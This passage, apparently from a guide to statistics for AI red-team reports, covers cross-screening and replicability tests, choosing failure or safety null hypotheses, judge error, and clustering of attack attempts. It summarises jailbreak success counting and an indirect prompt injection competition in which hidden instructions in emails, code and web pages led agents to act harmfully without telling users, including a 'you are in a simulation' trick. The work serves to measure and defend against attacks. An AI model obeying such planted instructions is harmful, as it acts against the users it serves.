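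A replicability claim is false if the null hypothesis is true in at least one part. Since the analyst must reject the hypothesis in both parts to make the claim, every false replicability claim involves a false rejection in at least one part. Let V₁ and V₂ be the numbers of false rejections in the first and second parts.

Because of the independence condition, the argument for cross-screening applies to each part in turn: whatever the other part contains, the chance of a false rejection is at most α/2. Therefore

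P(any false replicability claim) ≤ P(V₁ > 0) + P(V₂ > 0) ≤ α.

Halving α is worthwhile even though a claim already has to pass two tests. Suppose one category fails badly only in the first part and another fails badly only in the second. Each is certain to pass the test in the part where its failure is real, so a single chance result in the other part is enough to produce a false replicability claim. If the lab selects every category with a p-value of 0.05 or less and tests at 0.05 in each part, it will make at least one false replicability claim almost 10% of the time. Testing at 0.025 in each part lowers this to just under 5%.

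The proof limits the chance of any false rejection in either part. If there are no false rejections, every claim about at least one part is true, and so is every claim about both. A lab can therefore publish both kinds of claim from the same tests without dividing α again.

### From one team to two

As with random cross-screening, one analyst cannot freely explore both parts. Suppose all 12 categories are exactly at the tolerated rate, and the analyst tests the category that looked worst in the first part on that same part. The chance of a false claim there is then 1 − 0.975¹² = 26%, instead of the intended 2.5%. *Protocol for an Observational Study on the Effects of Giving Births* (Roy, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) calls choosing and testing on the same data double dipping.

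A single team can avoid the problem by using a preset selection rule, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. Roy and colleagues call this automated cross-screening. For example, the team might forward every outcome with a p-value below 0.025 and test each of the M forwarded outcomes at 0.025/M. But it then gives up the chance to read transcripts, follow a hunch or notice that a variable does not measure what its name suggests.

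Two-team cross-screening restores that freedom in both parts. Roy and colleagues carried it out in four steps:

1. Before looking at the outcomes, all the researchers meet to choose the factor that will divide the data and to list the outcomes they care about.
2. They form two teams. Each team receives one part and explores it without restriction.
3. Each team writes a testing plan for the part it has not seen, with an FWER of at most 0.025.
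4. The teams exchange plans and run each one on the part for which its authors wrote it. If either plan rejects a hypothesis, they claim an effect in at least one part. If both plans reject the same hypothesis, they make a replicability claim.

The two teams need a shared list of outcomes because they may test different outcomes if they explore freely, and an effect cannot replicate if only one team tests it. The 2022 protocol therefore limited replicability claims to outcomes on the list, but let each team add new hypotheses for claims about at least one part of the data.

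Exploration can also improve the tests themselves. For the protocol, Roy and colleagues simulated 16 outcomes in two groups and varied how many had a real effect in both. Forwarding only the outcomes with small p-values worked best when few had a real effect, but when many did, it was better to forward weaker candidates as well and give them a smaller share of α. The researchers found it hard to write an automatic rule to tell the two situations apart, but expected a team to recognise them by looking at the data.

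### The study of unwanted pregnancy

Roy and colleagues used the design to study how carrying an unwanted pregnancy to term affects a woman's later life. Their data came from the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which has followed a random third of the state's 1957 high school graduates. At about age 36, women answered questions about each of their pregnancies. The researchers counted a pregnancy as unwanted if the woman had not wanted to become pregnant then or to have another baby later. Most of the pregnancies occurred before 1973, when abortion was illegal in Wisconsin.

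The team paired each woman who had an unwanted pregnancy with a similar woman who had not had one by that date. They matched only on what was known up to then. For example, a woman who became pregnant at 18 may have missed college because of the pregnancy, so matching her on her final education would hide part of the effect.

The researchers divided the pairs by religion into 325 Catholic and 383 non-Catholic pairs. Some Catholic women may have had unwanted pregnancies because they followed their church's opposition to contraception. Among other women, a more likely reason was that the couple chose not to use contraception or used it incorrectly. Perhaps Catholics who obeyed the church on this point were more prone to depression than those who ignored it, which could explain a link between unwanted pregnancy and depression among Catholics but not among non-Catholics. Roy and colleagues acknowledge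 that the survey has no data on whether the church's teaching affected contraceptive use, so the argument for the split depends on outside evidence.

Each team had two statisticians and one maternal health researcher. Team A explored the Catholic data and planned the tests for non-Catholics, while Team B did the reverse.

Team A found more depression (p = 0.017) and lower self-acceptance among Catholic women who had had an unwanted pregnancy. It found no significant differences in physical health, smoking or drinking. The team was surprised to find that these women also had significantly higher incomes.

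The team looked for an explanation in social participation, job stability, divorces and separations, later education, and children from further unwanted pregnancies. The women had changed jobs more often and had more divorces or separations and more children from further unwanted pregnancies, all of which would more plausibly lower income than raise it. When the team broke income down by source, wages and business earnings did not differ significantly. The gap came from pensions, annuities and survivors' benefits. The team could not interpret this result, so it left income out of its plan, but it added the three new outcomes it had found during the search.

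The plan used serial gatekeeping in three stages and produced these results in the non-Catholic data:

| Stage | Effect of an unwanted pregnancy | Error level | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher depression score | 0.025 | Yes |
| 2 | Lower self-acceptance | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 2 | More divorces or separations | 0.00625 | Yes |
| 2 | More children from further unwanted pregnancies | 0.00625 | Yes |
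| 3 | More job changes | 0.025 | No |

**Team B**, exploring the non-Catholic data, concentrated on low positive affect, a component of the depression score that covers the statements "I felt as good as other people", "I was happy" and "I enjoyed life". Women who had had an unwanted pregnancy agreed less with these statements. The p-value was 0.0003 with no allowance for hidden bias, and 0.0082 at Γ = 1.2, which allows an unmeasured trait to change the odds of an unwanted pregnancy by 20%. The result held when the team restricted the analysis to closer matches and filled in missing answers from a later survey. The effect also seemed larger in women who were younger than their mid-twenties at the time of the pregnancy (p = 0.011).

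Team B wrote a fixed sequence of six tests, each at 0.025:

1. Low positive affect
2. Low positive affect at Γ = 1.2
3. Whether the effect on low positive affect varied with age
4. The overall depression score
5. The overall depression score at Γ = 1.2
6. The age difference at Γ = 1.2

In the Catholic data, the first test gave a p-value of 0.383, and the sequence ended there.

The study therefore supports four claims about at least one group, but no claim of replicability. Team A's plan made no allowance for hidden bias, so its four findings depend on the assumption that the matching captured every relevant difference between the women. A replication would have made that assumption less important.

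### Why depression did not replicate

The failure to replicate is weak evidence that Catholic women were unaffected. Roy and colleagues estimated that an unwanted pregnancy raised the depression score by 3.2 points among Catholics (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6) and 2.9 points among non-Catholics (0.1 to 5.5). Team A's p-value for the Catholic depression score was 0.017, below the 0.025 significance level available to Team B, so depression would have replicated if Team B had tested the overall score first and used the same test.

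Nobody can make that claim now, because we know the better order only in hindsight. Roy and colleagues call the agreement an informal hint, since Team A examined many outcomes before it settled on depression. They also calculated that if Team B had tested low positive affect and the overall score together, taken the smaller p-value and corrected for the choice, the corrected p-value would have been 0.029, just above the limit.

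They suggest that teams could use adaptive tests of this kind, which do not rely only on the measure that happened to look best in the other group. They also suggest a longer discussion before the split. Team A knew the survey better than Team B and considered more outcomes outside the shared list, which reduced the overlap between the plans.

### What other methods found in the same data

Roy and colleagues ran two prespecified analyses for comparison:

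| Method | Effects found in at least one group | Replicated effects |
|---|---|---|
| Two-team cross-screening | Depression, self-acceptance, divorces or separations, further unwanted pregnancies | None |
| Automated cross-screening | Depression | None |
| Holm's procedure on the full data | Depression, low positive affect | Not tested |

Automated cross-screening forwarded depression in both directions, so it did test for replication. But it also forwarded self-acceptance, low positive affect and physical complaints from the non-Catholic data. With four tests in the Catholic data, Holm's procedure required the smallest p-value to be at most 0.025/4 = 0.00625, and the p-value for depression, 0.017, was well above that. Cross-screening also forwarded income from the Catholic data, using part of α on the difference that Team A had decided was not worth testing.

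Of the four findings from the two-team analysis, exploration was needed to uncover only divorces or separations and further unwanted pregnancies. Roy and colleagues describe self-acceptance as an outcome that the prespecified methods did not consider, but automated cross-screening forwarded it from both groups and failed to confirm it. The comparison covers a single dataset whose true effects are unknown, so the longer list does not prove that two-team cross-screening is generally more powerful. Holm's procedure found low positive affect, which the two-team analysis missed.

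### Reporting the size of an effect

Readers of a red-team report will want to know how high a failure rate is, as well as whether it exceeds a limit. Selection distorts confidence intervals just as it distorts significance tests. If the true failure rate in all 12 categories equals the tolerated rate, and a lab publishes only the 95% intervals that exclude the tolerated rate, every published interval misses the true rate.

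With two teams, each can choose which outcomes to report intervals for before it sees the data used to compute them. Roy and colleagues show that 97.5% intervals then keep the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value, at or below 5%. A team can choose any outcome it finds interesting, including one whose signal is too weak to justify a test.

### Effects that exist in only one part

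The design needs at least two people, and it works poorly when the effect differs between the parts. Suppose privacy leaks succeed in 12 of 50 attempts in the first part and 2 of 50 in the second. The team that explored the first part forwards the category, but the test in the second part gives a p-value of 0.72. The team that explored the second part sees a rate of 4% and forwards other categories, so nobody tests privacy leaks in the first part, where the problem is obvious, and the lab makes no claim about them. A test on all 100 attempts with a plain Bonferroni correction requires 13 successes, so the 14 observed would have been enough to detect the failure.

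For researchers who expect such differences, Roy and colleagues propose a variant that randomly divides the data into parts of 20%, 20% and 60%. Team A explores the first part, Team B explores the second, and each plans tests for the 80% it has not explored. Both teams see some data from every group, so either can propose a test for one group alone or for each group separately. In the example, a team might notice that privacy leaks are concentrated in one group and test for them there.

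The price is a smaller planning sample. Take a category with a true failure rate of 15% in both groups, and suppose a team forwards only that category and tests it at 0.025:

| | Equal split by group | 20/20/60 split |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts each team explores | 50 | 20 |
| Chance that the category shows a rate of 5% or less there | 1% | 18% |
| Attempts in the confirming test | 50 | 80 |
| Chance that the test succeeds | 64% | 87% |

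The gain in the last row applies to a test that pools the groups. A replicability claim needs a separate test in each group, and the 80 attempts include only about 40 from each, compared with 50 under the equal split. Roy and colleagues leave a comparison of the two designs to future research.

Roy and colleagues also describe ways to divide the data into four groups by two factors at once, such as religion and college education. Two teams can each explore two groups and plan tests for the other two, or four teams can each explore three groups and plan tests for the fourth. Either way, each group's plan gets an error level of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. With 100 attempts per category, each group would have 25, and a category would need five successes in those 25 attempts to pass. A category with a true failure rate of 15% would pass only 32% of the time, about half as often as with two groups of 50.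 Roy and colleagues recommend a single split unless there is statistical power to spare.

Two teams can be worthwhile even if the split is random. Results can depend heavily on how a team analyses its data, and Roy and colleagues cite a project in which many research teams reached very different answers to the same question from the same dataset. If two teams working separately confirm the same effect, it is less likely to be due to one team's choices.

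### Newer tests for replicability

Statisticians have also made replicability tests more powerful without adding teams. One improvement applies when nobody has specified the direction of an effect in advance, as when a lab wants to know whether a new model's failure rate has changed. The usual method takes the larger of the two teams' p-values for an increase and the larger of their p-values for a decrease, then doubles the smaller of these to account for testing both directions. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Directional Replicability*, prove that the doubling is unnecessary when the claim is that the effect holds in more than about half of the studies, which includes two out of two. If the p-values for an increase are 0.03 and 0.04, the combined p-value is 0.04 instead of 0.08.

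With two parts, a claim in one direction requires both estimates to point that way. If one part has a strong real increase and the other has no effect, a false claim of a replicated decrease is practically impossible, which leaves only the chance of falsely claiming a replicated increase. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed estimates.

The result also raises the possibility that the simulations in the 2022 protocol overstate the advantage of automated cross-screening. With one replicable effect among 16 outcomes and an allowance for hidden bias of Γ = 1.2, its power exceeded that of Holm's procedure on the larger p-values by almost 0.5. But Roy and colleagues had doubled the p-values for Holm's procedure. The true advantage is smaller if the doubling is also unnecessary for the permutation tests they used.

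Another approach reduces the correction for testing many hypotheses. AdaFilter, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, drops hypotheses that have little chance of replicating and corrects only for those that remain. With two parts, it finds the largest threshold t, up to α, for which

t × (number of hypotheses whose smaller p-value is below t) ≤ α.

It then claims replication for the hypotheses whose larger p-value is also below t. If four of the lab's 12 categories have a smaller p-value below 0.0125, t is 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Fraud assistance would pass because its larger p-value is 0.0118.

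*Uniformly Improved Adaptive Filtering Procedures for Replicability Testing with FWER Control* (Tran, October 2026) replaces the Bonferroni corrections inside AdaFilter with slightly looser ones that rely on independence. In the example, the threshold t becomes 0.0127, the solution to 1 − (1 − t)⁴ = 0.05. A sequential version removes each confirmed hypothesis from the count and recalculates, much as Holm's procedure does. The new methods never yield fewer claims than their AdaFilter counterparts on the same data.

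The gains are usually modest. Tran analysed 45,101 gene-expression measurements from five comparisons of normal and genetically altered mice. The original AdaFilter found 104 effects that replicated in all five comparisons, its existing sequential version found 138, and Tran's sequential version found 139. In a simulation that deliberately placed the p-values close to the thresholds, power rose from 0.12 with the original method to nearly 1 with Tran's, but p-values in real data will rarely fall that way.

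AdaFilter and Tran's versions of it also need a stronger condition than the Bogomolov–Heller procedure, because their proofs require all the p-values to be independent, even those for different categories in the same part. One judge's errors could be correlated across the 12 categories, which would violate that condition. The FWER stayed under control in Tran's additional simulations with correlated p-values, but these covered only certain patterns of correlation. The methods also work from a fixed list of hypotheses, so they can replace automated cross-screening but cannot suggest a new category to test, which Team A's exploration did.

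## Choosing whether a test must show a failure or its absence

The red-team tests so far have all used the null hypothesis that a category's failure rate is no higher than the tolerated rate. A lab that wants to reassure its readers has to show that the rate is low enough, which requires the opposite null hypothesis. The choice of null hypothesis determines whether the statistics limit false alarms or false reassurance. The lab has to say which rate it is testing before it chooses.

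### Which rate the hypothesis is about

Suppose a lab reports a 5% failure rate for fraud assistance. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the number is meaningful only as an estimate of a defined probability. The definition must state which harmful goals the attackers pursue and how often each comes up, what counts as success, what methods and access the attackers have, and how the lab combines repeated tries at the same goal.

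The rule for counting repeated tries can greatly change the reported success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study in which the researchers' own attack method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model and a rival method on 31%. The researchers drew one response per request for the rival method but 392 for their own, and counted a success if the most promising of the 392 was harmful. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no attack method. At a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests worked at least once.

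A reader cannot convert a rate per try into a rate per 392 tries without knowing how the successes are spread across requests. If every request in a category has a 1% chance of working on each try, about 98% of them will work within 392 tries. If one request in 100 always works and the others never do, the rate is 1% both per try and after 392 tries. A lab that worries about persistent attackers should therefore set its tolerated rate for persistent attacks rather than for single tries. It could define an attempt as up to 50 tries at one goal and count it as a success if any try works.

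The mix of goals and attacks matters just as much. If 100 strong attacks succeed 10% of the time, adding 900 that never work lowers the overall success rate to 1%. Some test requests are also not harmful. One benchmark had ten requests under "political activities", and its creators reported success rates above 80% on them for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

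The lab also needs to know how often its judge is wrong. On average, the observed rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of harmless responses the judge flags) × (1 − true rate).

An over-strict judge produces false claims of failure. If it flags 2% of harmless responses, a model that never fails will show a failure rate of about 2%, and no amount of testing will show that its rate is below 1%. A lenient judge produces false claims of safety. If it never flags a harmless response but misses half the real failures, a model with a true failure rate of 2% will appear to have a rate of 1%. A judge's overall accuracy does not determine how much it distorts the observed rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected observed rates are 60% and 46% because the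 judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

### The two null hypotheses

Once the lab has defined the rate, it can test either of two null hypotheses. To support a failure claim, it tries to reject the hypothesis that the rate is at or below the tolerated rate. To support a safety claim, it tries to reject the hypothesis that the rate is at or above it. The lab with 12 categories, 100 attempts in each and a tolerated rate of 5% could then make these claims:

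| Successes in 100 attempts | One category tested at 0.05 | Each of 12 categories after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Safety claim | No claim |
| 2 to 9 | No claim | No claim |
| 10 to 12 | Failure claim | No claim |
| 13 or more | Failure claim | Failure claim |

In the table, the two kinds of claim are separate analyses. A plan that allows both for the same category must split α between them, because both claims are false if the rate is exactly 5%.

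Many results support neither claim. If five of 100 attempts in a category succeed, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%. After the correction, even a category with no successes does not support a safety claim, because a model at the tolerated rate of 5% has a 0.59% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.42%.

When a lab tests for failures, controlling the family-wise error rate (FWER) limits false alarms. A stricter significance level makes false alarms rarer, but the lab misses more real failures. With the Bonferroni correction for 12 categories, the chance of detecting a true failure rate of 8% falls from 28% to 6%. For a rate of 10% it falls from 55% to 20%, and for 15% from 94% to 75%.

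When a lab tests for safety, the same control limits how often the lab wrongly calls a dangerous category safe. A stricter level makes this error less likely but leaves more safe categories without a safety claim.

### What each test rewards

If the test must show a failure, a lab that wants to look safe benefits from collecting little data. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% in all 12 categories, twice the tolerated rate. With 100 attempts per category and the Bonferroni correction, the lab has a 7% chance of finding no significant failure. With 20 attempts, a category needs five failures to reach significance, and that chance rises to 59%. The lab could then truthfully write that no category significantly exceeded the tolerated rate.

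The correction also gives the lab an excuse to dismiss a failure. If fraud assistance succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts, the p-value is 0.0043, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0042, and the lab can say that the finding "did not survive correction". The observed rate is still more than twice the limit, and an uncorrected 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 20%, but a reader might think the problem went away. The lab can even create this excuse by testing more categories. Thirteen successes are enough for a failure claim with 12 categories, but not if the lab adds 28 harmless ones and corrects for 40.

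Splitting the data does not remove these incentives. The lab could choose the categories that look safest and test only those for failures on the held-out data, where it would probably find none.

With the safety test, a lab that has too little data cannot make a safety claim. If it makes only 20 attempts in a category and none succeed, the p-value at a tolerated rate of 5% is 0.36, so it has to test more before it can reassure anyone. A category it never tests has no safety claim either, although readers will notice the gap only if they know which categories to expect.

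A lab can pass the safety test by attacking badly, because weak attacks, easy goals and a lenient judge all lower the measured rate. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, in which the red team tries its procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a red team breaks such a model in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable model in 10%. A single campaign without a success then makes the odds that a new model is acceptable nine times higher. If the red team instead breaks acceptable models in 85% of campaigns, the same result makes the odds only 1.5 times higher. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, but they show why readers cannot weigh a clean result without knowing how good the attack was.

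### How many clean attempts a safety claim needs

Suppose the tolerated rate is 1% and the lab sees no successes in n independent attempts. If the true rate were exactly 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99ⁿ, and any higher rate would make it less likely. A safety claim at the 0.05 level therefore needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1,

which means 299 attempts. If the lab tests 12 categories and applies the Bonferroni correction, 0.05 becomes 0.05/12 and each category needs 546 attempts. The total rises from 3,588 to 6,552.

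| Tolerated rate | Clean attempts for one category | Clean attempts for each of 12, after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 107 |
| 1% | 299 | 546 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,478 |

The correction increases the number of requests needed by about 80%, while a tenfold stricter tolerated rate increases it tenfold. A limit on the overall failure rate does not establish the same limit for each category. If a lab saw no failures in 3,000 requests spread evenly over 12 categories, it could claim a rate below 1% for the whole set, but each category would have only 250 requests, too few to support the same claim for that category.

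Kaur suggests publishing the upper confidence limit whether or not it meets a target. No successes in 520 attempts, the size of AdvBench, gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.57%, and no successes in 2,100 gives 0.14%. A reader with a stricter tolerance than the lab's can compare these limits with their own.

A rule that allows no successes can fail good models. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 attempts. The lab can plan for this by making 473 attempts and allowing one success, which also keeps the chance of a false safety claim at 5%. But it must choose the rule in advance. If it passes models with no successes in 299 attempts, but extends the test to 473 whenever it sees one, a model with a true rate of exactly 1% will pass 7.6% of the time.

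Passing at the 0.05 level also does not mean the model has a 95% chance of being safe. Kaur compares a failure rate of 1% with one of 0.5%. A run of 299 clean attempts is only 4.5 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. A regulator might start out thinking the two rates equally plausible and consider releasing the worse model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's rule, that regulator should ask for evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean attempts.

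### Claiming that every category is safe

A lab that wants to claim that all 12 categories are below the tolerated rate can test each one at 0.05, without the Bonferroni correction, provided it makes no claim unless all 12 pass. Each category then needs 299 clean attempts.

The claim is false if at least one category is at or above the tolerated rate. Such a category has at most a 0.05 chance of passing its test. All 12 categories can pass only if that one does, so the chance of a false claim is also at most 0.05, however many categories there are and however their results depend on one another. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is a union (at least one category is unsafe) and the claim is an intersection (every category is safe).

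Claiming safety for whichever categories happened to pass is different, because the lab then has 12 chances to be wrong. If every category has a failure rate of exactly 1% and the lab makes 299 attempts in each, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. With 546 attempts in each, the chance is just under 5%.

A lab can switch from one claim to the other without noticing. Suppose it plans to claim that all 12 categories are safe, but privacy leaks fail the test. If it drops that category and announces that the other 11 are safe, it is claiming safety for whichever categories passed, and that claim required 546 attempts in each. It can claim safety for a smaller group without correction only if it chose the group before seeing the results. A fixed sequence is a useful compromise, because the lab tests the categories in a preset order and keeps the safety claims it made before the first category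 that does not pass.

The uncorrected test needs relatively few attempts but is hard to pass. If a model's true rate is 0.1% in every category, the chance of no successes in 299 attempts in each of the 12 categories is only 2.8%. If a lab instead made 1,000 attempts per category and allowed up to four successes in each, it would keep the same protection against a false claim, and this model would pass 96% of the time. That test takes 12,000 attempts, more than three times as many.

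### How drug trials treat adverse events

Drug trials have a similar imbalance between benefits and harms. De Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* that a trial usually tests one or a few benefits but may record several hundred kinds of adverse event. Researchers sort these events into categories with a standard medical dictionary, much as labs sort failures. They can limit the number of tests for benefits by naming the main outcomes in advance. Evans (2011) observes in *Adverse effects* that researchers can rarely do this fully for harms, because a new drug may cause something nobody expected.

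ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics that the FDA publishes, says researchers should always consider correcting for multiple tests in confirmatory analyses, and should explain in their plan how they will do it or why they need not. For harms, the guideline calls a correction appropriate but adds that "the Type II error is usually of more concern", meaning the error of missing a real harm. It also allows p-values to be used to flag differences in harms that deserve a closer look.

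Reassuring claims require stronger evidence. Under ICH E9, a company that claims its drug is safer than another, or equally safe, needs confirmatory evidence similar to that required for a claim of benefit. Most trials aim only to show that there is no unacceptable difference in harms. For that purpose, the guideline recommends confidence intervals over significance tests, because an interval shows how imprecise the evidence on rare events is.

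The *New England Journal of Medicine* goes further than ICH E9. Its guidelines for authors, quoted in *The NEJM Issues New Guidelines on Statistical Reporting* (2019), require no correction for multiple testing when testing for harms, unless the harm is a primary outcome. The editors accept error rates above 0.05 in these tests because the data may reveal a problem in a particular organ system.

Whether to correct for multiple tests is a separate question from what to publish. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reporting standard for harms in randomised trials. Under this standard, researchers should report every harm they planned to measure, including those that were not significant or had no events. They should explain why they left out any outcome and say where readers can find the data. The standard strongly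 advises against cutoffs such as "harms in at least 5% of participants". It does not prescribe a correction for multiple tests, but researchers should discuss multiplicity and selective analysis among the study's limitations.

Two of its warnings apply directly to red-team reports. Grouping events can hide a serious harm among milder ones, for example when researchers count migraines with ordinary headaches. The word "safe" can suggest there are no harms when the researchers only judged that the benefits outweighed them. The newer general standard, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, also recommends reporting all adverse events, whether or not the treatment caused them.

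Published drug trials often fall well short of good practice in reporting harms. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 184 drug trials from four leading medical journals. In 89% of them, the researchers reported only some of the adverse events they had collected, and 26% used a frequency cutoff to choose which events to report. About 47% of the reports gave p-values for harms, although the trials generally lacked the power for such tests. Only three corrected for multiple tests, and two of those corrected only for the comparisons between treatment groups for each event, not for all the tests they had run.

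Phillips and colleagues also found a medical trial comparable to a red-team report with no failures. In the trial, 14 patients on the drug clopidogrel and 19 on placebo had at least one adverse event, and the researchers concluded that there was no significant increase in adverse events. The test had a 13% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. The 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 17 percentage points to an increase of nearly seven, so the trial could not rule out a meaningful rise in harm.

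Phillips and Cornelius (2020) surveyed 64 trial statisticians for *Understanding current practice, identifying barriers and exploring priorities for adverse event analysis*. They found that 80% typically compared harms by subjective judgement, 33% used significance tests, and all wanted better guidance. Medical standards are therefore a better model for AI labs than medical practice.

The parallel has a limit that strengthens the case for disclosure in red teaming. Patients get headaches on placebo too, so one headache in the drug group is almost no evidence about the drug. But a red-team success that the judge has scored correctly came from the model itself, so even one proves that the failure is possible. A test is needed only to establish how often it happens. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise distinguish red teaming to find examples from red teaming to measure rates, and direct their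 criticism at the latter.

### Whether to correct failure claims

The argument for correcting failure claims is that false alarms do harm. A lab that announces a nonexistent failure may retrain the model to refuse legitimate requests, or may delay a release unnecessarily. Phillips and colleagues warn that a chance imbalance could stop a drug trial too early. Outside evaluators have another reason to correct. If some of the failures they publish are noise, the lab can use those errors to discredit the rest.

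The argument against correcting for multiple tests is that missed failures usually do more harm than false alarms, and that the correction favours the party that would rather not report failures. Phillips and colleagues note that a trial may record so many kinds of event that any correction would make a finding untenable. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues agree that the Bonferroni correction tends to miss real harms, but warn that uncorrected tests produce too many false positives. They suggest treating unexpected harms as signals to investigate, without drawing firm conclusions from them. Of the 18 methods they found for detecting such signals, seven control some kind of error rate. Five of these control the false discovery rate, and only one controls the family-wise error rate (FWER).

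For red teaming, the argument against correction is persuasive about what a lab should disclose and investigate, but weaker about what it may assert. A lab should publish the counts and intervals for every category it tested, significant or not, and investigate any category that looks bad, even if it hasn't passed a corrected test. It can still reserve the term "failure claim" for results that pass a corrected test.

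A lab can run a follow-up test more easily than a drug company, which would have to recruit new patients. A lab that reports only that a finding was not significant after correction has chosen not to run one. For example, fraud assistance had 12 successes in 100 attempts, just short of the corrected threshold. If the lab makes 200 new attempts in that category alone, it can test them at the full 0.05 level, and 16 successes will support a failure claim. If the true rate is 10%, the new test has an 86% chance of detecting the failure, compared with 20% for the original corrected test.

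## Dividing red-team data into independent parts

The guarantees so far assume that the attempts are independent and that nothing learned from the held-out data affects the plan for testing it. Red-team data often break both assumptions, because attackers copy one another, reuse what works and talk to colleagues. Before dividing the data, a lab therefore has to decide what counts as one attempt and which attempts to group together.

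### What counts as one attempt

An adaptive campaign counts as one attempt. Kaur explains that a second attempt means rerunning the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) count in a similar way in *Gandalf the Red*. They work at Lakera, an AI security company that runs an online game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. They use the attacker's session as the unit and measure the share of sessions in which the defence blocks every attack.

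Attempts that start afresh can still resemble one another if they come from the same template. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho), measures how strongly. It is 0 if two attempts from one template are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they always have the same result. For m attempts from one template, the variance of the total is the sum of m equal variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. The variance is therefore larger than for independent attempts by a factor of

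1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. In Kaur's example, m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, so the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. If a lab's 100 attempts at fraud assistance come from four templates with 25 attempts each, they carry about as much information as 29 independent attempts.

An analyst who ignores the templates will make far more false claims than the tests' nominal error rate implies. The last column below uses the beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own success rate.

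| Claim and true failure rate | Chance of a false claim, independent attempts | Chance with 25 attempts per template and ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure claim after ten or more successes in 100 attempts; true rate 5% | 2.8% | 13% |
| Safety claim after 300 clean attempts; true rate 1% | 4.9% | 23% |

Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model over dividing the sample size by the design effect, which is only an approximation. The two can differ considerably. Multiplying the usual 299 clean attempts by a design effect of 3.4 gives 1,017, but under the beta-binomial model 625 are enough if they come from 25 templates. Writing more templates reduces the number further, to 299 if each attempt has its own.

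A lab can roughly estimate ρ by rerunning attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Its 464 participants hid instructions in emails, code and web pages to make AI agents do something harmful without telling the user. Of their 271,588 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. When the organisers reran a selection of the successful attacks, those that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again at least half the time.

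If a share p of all attempts succeed, an exact repeat of a successful attempt should succeed with probability p + ρ(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of exact repeats. If p is around 1% and such repeats succeed 50% of the time, ρ is about 0.5. Ten exact repeats would then have a design effect of 5.5 and provide less information than two independent attempts.

### Keeping related attempts together

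To keep clusters whole, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, a lab must first decide what the clusters are. Attackers usually learn from one campaign to the next, so dividing the data by attacker is safer. If they learn nothing between campaigns, the lab can divide it by campaign.

Dziemian and colleagues searched the competition's successful attacks for nearly identical texts. The largest group contained 63 attacks in which one person told the model it was inside a simulation. These attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A random split of individual attempts would have put copies on both sides, so the trick would have seemed to replicate.

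Dividing the data by attacker would have kept those 63 attacks together, but it would have separated another group of 19 near-identical attacks written by nine people. A lab can find such groups with the method used in the competition, which converts each text into a list of numbers and links any two texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The lab can then combine all groups that share an attacker and put each combined group entirely in one part of the split.

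If a popular template links nearly all the attackers, their data may form a single block, which the lab cannot split into two independent parts. It is easier to recruit two groups of attackers at the start and keep them from sharing notes.

The number of attackers also matters less than how evenly they divide the tries. About 50 people made 88% of the tries in the competition. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) found that about 50 of 324 paid crowdworkers at Anthropic produced 80% of the attacks. If the competition's 50 most active people had contributed equally, each would have made about 4,800 tries. Even with ρ as low as 0.01, the design effect would be 49, and their 239,000 tries would be worth about 4,900 independent ones.

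Assigning each attacker by coin toss could put most of the prolific ones on the same side of the split. To avoid this, the lab can rank attackers by number of attempts, pair neighbours in the ranking, and split each pair by coin toss.

### Choosing the dividing factor

A random split leaves the same flaws in both parts. A lab that wants to expose them needs to split the data by a more meaningful factor, as Roy and colleagues did with religion. They cite a similar argument from the FDA, which often requires two trials of a new drug. Two trials that differ in design can be more persuasive than two with the same design, because an unrecognised flaw in one is less likely to affect the other.

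| Dividing factor | What agreement helps rule out | What could still mislead both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | Any flaw in the whole dataset |
| Internal or external testers | One group's incentives or inside knowledge | A shared judge or attack library |
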